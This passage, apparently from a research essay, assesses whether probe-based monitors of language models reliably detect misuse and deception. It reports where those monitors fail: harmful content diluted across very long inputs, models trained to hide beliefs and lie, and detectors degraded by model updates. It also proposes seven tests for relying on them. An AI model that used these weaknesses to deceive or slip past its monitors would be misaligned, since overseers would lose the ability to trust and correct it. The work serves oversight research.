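Many evaluations leave out cases near a category's boundary. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that found 93.1% of harmful passages while flagging about 5% of harmless conversations. The labels came from a language model that worked through a set of policy questions and labelled a passage only if every plausible answer led to the same verdict. The researchers left the uncertain passages out of both training and testing, so the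 93.1% applies to fairly clear cases.

People disagree about boundary cases too, as speakers on Rossel Island did about green and blue. When human judges split evenly on a case, no detector can agree with all of them. Overseers need to decide what a detector should do in such cases before they can measure whether it does so.

### Detectors in unfamiliar conditions

Detectors also fail when inputs change in ways that nobody designed to fool them. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that detectors of harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on other data. The simplest detector that Kramár and colleagues tried averaged its score over all the tokens in a request. It missed 99% of attacks buried in very long inputs, because a few harmful lines barely moved the average. A redesigned detector missed 3%.

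How well detectors catch deception depends heavily on how closely the new lies resemble the training examples. Studies often measure a detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five detectors scored 1.000 on familiar data, but the best score on two new sets combined was 0.722. Four of the five did very well on one new set, which resembled the training data in that identical answers were honest or deceptive depending on the instructions. On the other set, where the deception was in what the model said, none scored above 0.706. An earlier detector for a much larger model had reached 0.964 on that set, so model size may also matter.

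The most worrying evidence comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study. It first tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Three of the detectors relied on the models' representations or on the probabilities of their answers. These had averaged between 0.81 and 0.85 for liars and honest speakers combined, where 0.5 is chance, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained liars. This was partly because the cut-off for calling an answer a lie no longer separated lies from honest answers, even though lies still tended to score higher. One detector's AUROC, which doesn't depend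 on the cut-off, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the lying models' written reasoning, still scored 0.82. This comparison favoured it, because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They had little choice, because labelling a statement as a lie requires finding out what the model believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. Tests can therefore include only lies that some method can detect.

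Some results are encouraging. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that asking a censored model whether its own answer was deceptive works well, and that detectors trained on representations are an alternative that takes little compute. But the English word "deception" may group together cases that models represent separately, as a grue word groups green and blue. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), picking the best single detector raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108.

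### A standard for reliance

Before overseers rely on a concept that models seem to share with people, the evidence should pass seven tests:

| Test | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Independent cases | Only models with common ancestry, training text or design agree |
| A grid not built from the expected answer | Agreement disappears when the test includes cases that separate the label from its rivals |
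| A suitable null model | Untrained models, random directions or shuffles within a topic do about as well |
| Extensions checked against people | People who know the label can't predict which new cases the feature responds to |
| Boundary and unfamiliar cases | Agreement is high on clear, familiar cases but near chance on others |
| Evidence that the model uses the feature | Changing the feature leaves the model's behaviour as it was |
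| Stability under further training | The feature changes its extension, or the detector fails, after an update |

So far, whole representations come closest to passing the test of independence, because they match well even between models that each learned a single language. The evidence that individual features match still comes mostly from models with similar designs that were trained on overlapping text.

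Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, show why the grid and the null model matter. They studied models that falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. To build a detector, they had a model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between its average representations in the two kinds of role. But nearly every lie in this test was a denial of knowledge, so checking whether a reply contained such a denial, without looking inside the model, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

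They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They also scored the replies with 1,000 random directions as a null model, and the role-play detectors did no better than random directions often do. They built a second detector by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This detector separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. Keeping the wording the same while varying whether the model knows the answer is like showing speakers wet and dry objects of the same colour. The second detector's results show that researchers can pass this test if they look for the right contrast.

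Features also need null models, because dictionaries trained on random networks can receive convincing labels and different seeds produce different features. The labels may provide a simple check. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave a language model only the features' labels, it predicted with 88% accuracy which features would reappear under other seeds.

Few studies check extensions against people's judgments. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the labels of 30 features from a medical search system and predicted whether each feature would respond to a given passage. Their combined predictions were right for 27 features, and the other three responded when the experts had predicted they would not. The features came from the 60 with the best labels, so this accuracy is closer to an upper limit than an average.

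More often, language models both write the labels and grade them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this a self-referential loop in *DECODE*, and they built a tool that brings people back into the process. The tool treats agreement among several models' labels as a sign that the labels are reliable, though its designers accept that such agreement may reflect only the models' shared biases, the weakness Goel and colleagues found in model judges.

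Detectors have a poor record on boundary and unfamiliar cases. Most do much worse on disguised requests, new kinds of lies or models trained to deceive than on familiar examples.

Evidence that a model uses a feature is easier to obtain, since researchers can change the feature and observe the effect. But passing this test does not make up for failing another. In a small experiment, Al Zami and colleagues added their role-play direction to a model's representations, and the model disclosed a hidden fact less often. The direction affected behaviour, but when used as a detector it mainly tracked the wording of denials.

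Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested stability systematically by training detectors on two models, updating the models in up to 12 ways, and running the old detectors again. Storing the models' weights less precisely rarely affected the detectors. After further training, between 43% and 54% of the detectors lost at least 0.05 AUROC. The damage was worst for detectors of personal information (57% across all updates) and mildest for one that distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones that looked similar (8%).

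Detectors retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. Realigning the old and new representations, without new labels, repaired all 111 cases in Duan's repair test that needed it. This is encouraging for routine updates, but none of the updates tested trained a model to evade its detector.

How strictly to apply these tests depends on what is at stake. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that only selects conversations for a person to read can be useful even if it tracks something that merely correlates with lying. A claim that a model has no hidden goal needs evidence from all seven tests, and Cooney and colleagues conclude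 that current detectors are far from supporting it.

### Whether overseers need universality

An overseer is usually responsible for a particular model and can train and test a detector on that model alone, as Alfano and colleagues did with a model called Beam. Their detector catches the same number of attacks on Beam whether or not other models have a similar feature. On this argument, overseers don't need to know whether features are universal, though the question is scientifically interesting.

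The argument for universality is that models change quickly and labelled examples are expensive. If concepts carried over from one model to the next, so could the checks on them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested this by describing each input through its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, a₁ to aₖ:

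R(x) = (angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ))

This list has k numbers for every model, however many dimensions its own vectors have, so a detector trained on one model's lists can run on another's without adjustment. Depending on the task, transferred detectors kept an average of 85% to 99% of their advantage over chance. For one set of unsafe replies, AUROC was 0.949 when the detector ran on the model it was trained on and 0.864 when it was trained on another model. Since chance is 0.5, the transferred detector kept 0.364/0.449, or 81%, of its advantage.

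Transfer can also fail completely. A detector that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, which wasn't one of the models in those averages. A detector trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred detector missed it. Transfer losses were also larger when the researchers allowed only 10% false alarms, which is closer to how people would use a detector. An overseer can't tell from a transferred detector's outputs that it has failed, so the new model still needs labelled examples for a test, though perhaps fewer than for training.

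*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception detector trained on one family of small models worked on two others. The researchers had asked the models to lie. Transfer between families also held up less well under controls than transfer between languages.

A more basic reason to want universality is that a capable model may conceal its lies well, which would leave overseers with no labelled examples from it and no way to validate a detector on it. Their best evidence would then be known lies from other models, which would count only if the models represented lying in the same way. Transfer is also hardest to test in this case, and the results for models trained to lie are a reason not to assume it.

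Overseers therefore don't need universality for a model that people can test directly, though it would make oversight easier and might be essential where people can't. It is also not sufficient, since Gemma and Gemini agree about "lack", and a judge that shares a model's mistakes will agree with it about them. Overseers need universality to ensure that a concept already checked against people keeps the same extension in the next model.

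### Concepts for which people have no word

All of this assumes that overseers know which concept to look for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines have concepts people lack. Their example is move 37 of the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and the idea behind it, if there was a general one, still has no name.

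Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest coining a new word for such a concept, as a reminder that its extension is still unknown. Researchers will be tempted to use the nearest English label instead, and then to see the human concept in it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. But they also describe earlier work in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so a concept that is new to people may still be one they can learn.

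A description can sometimes replace a missing word, as "fresh tree leaves" does on Rossel Island. In the experiments that found "lack", Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short or flattering ones. On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the target. When the researchers replaced each new word with Gemma's own description of it, the answers moved 83% of the way. The first single-word synonym that Gemma offered moved them only 25% of the way. So a model can sometimes explain in a few sentences what no existing word conveys to it. But the researchers chose these seven concepts, and people already understand all of them.

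Typologists use sorting tasks to study concepts that have no words, and overseers could do the same for a model's unnamed concepts. They would show people cases where a feature is active and cases where it isn't, then ask them to sort new ones. If people learn to sort the new cases by whether the feature is active, overseers can name the concept and check its boundary like any other. If people can't, a name would only give overseers false confidence, and it would be better to restrict what the model may do when that feature affects its decisions.
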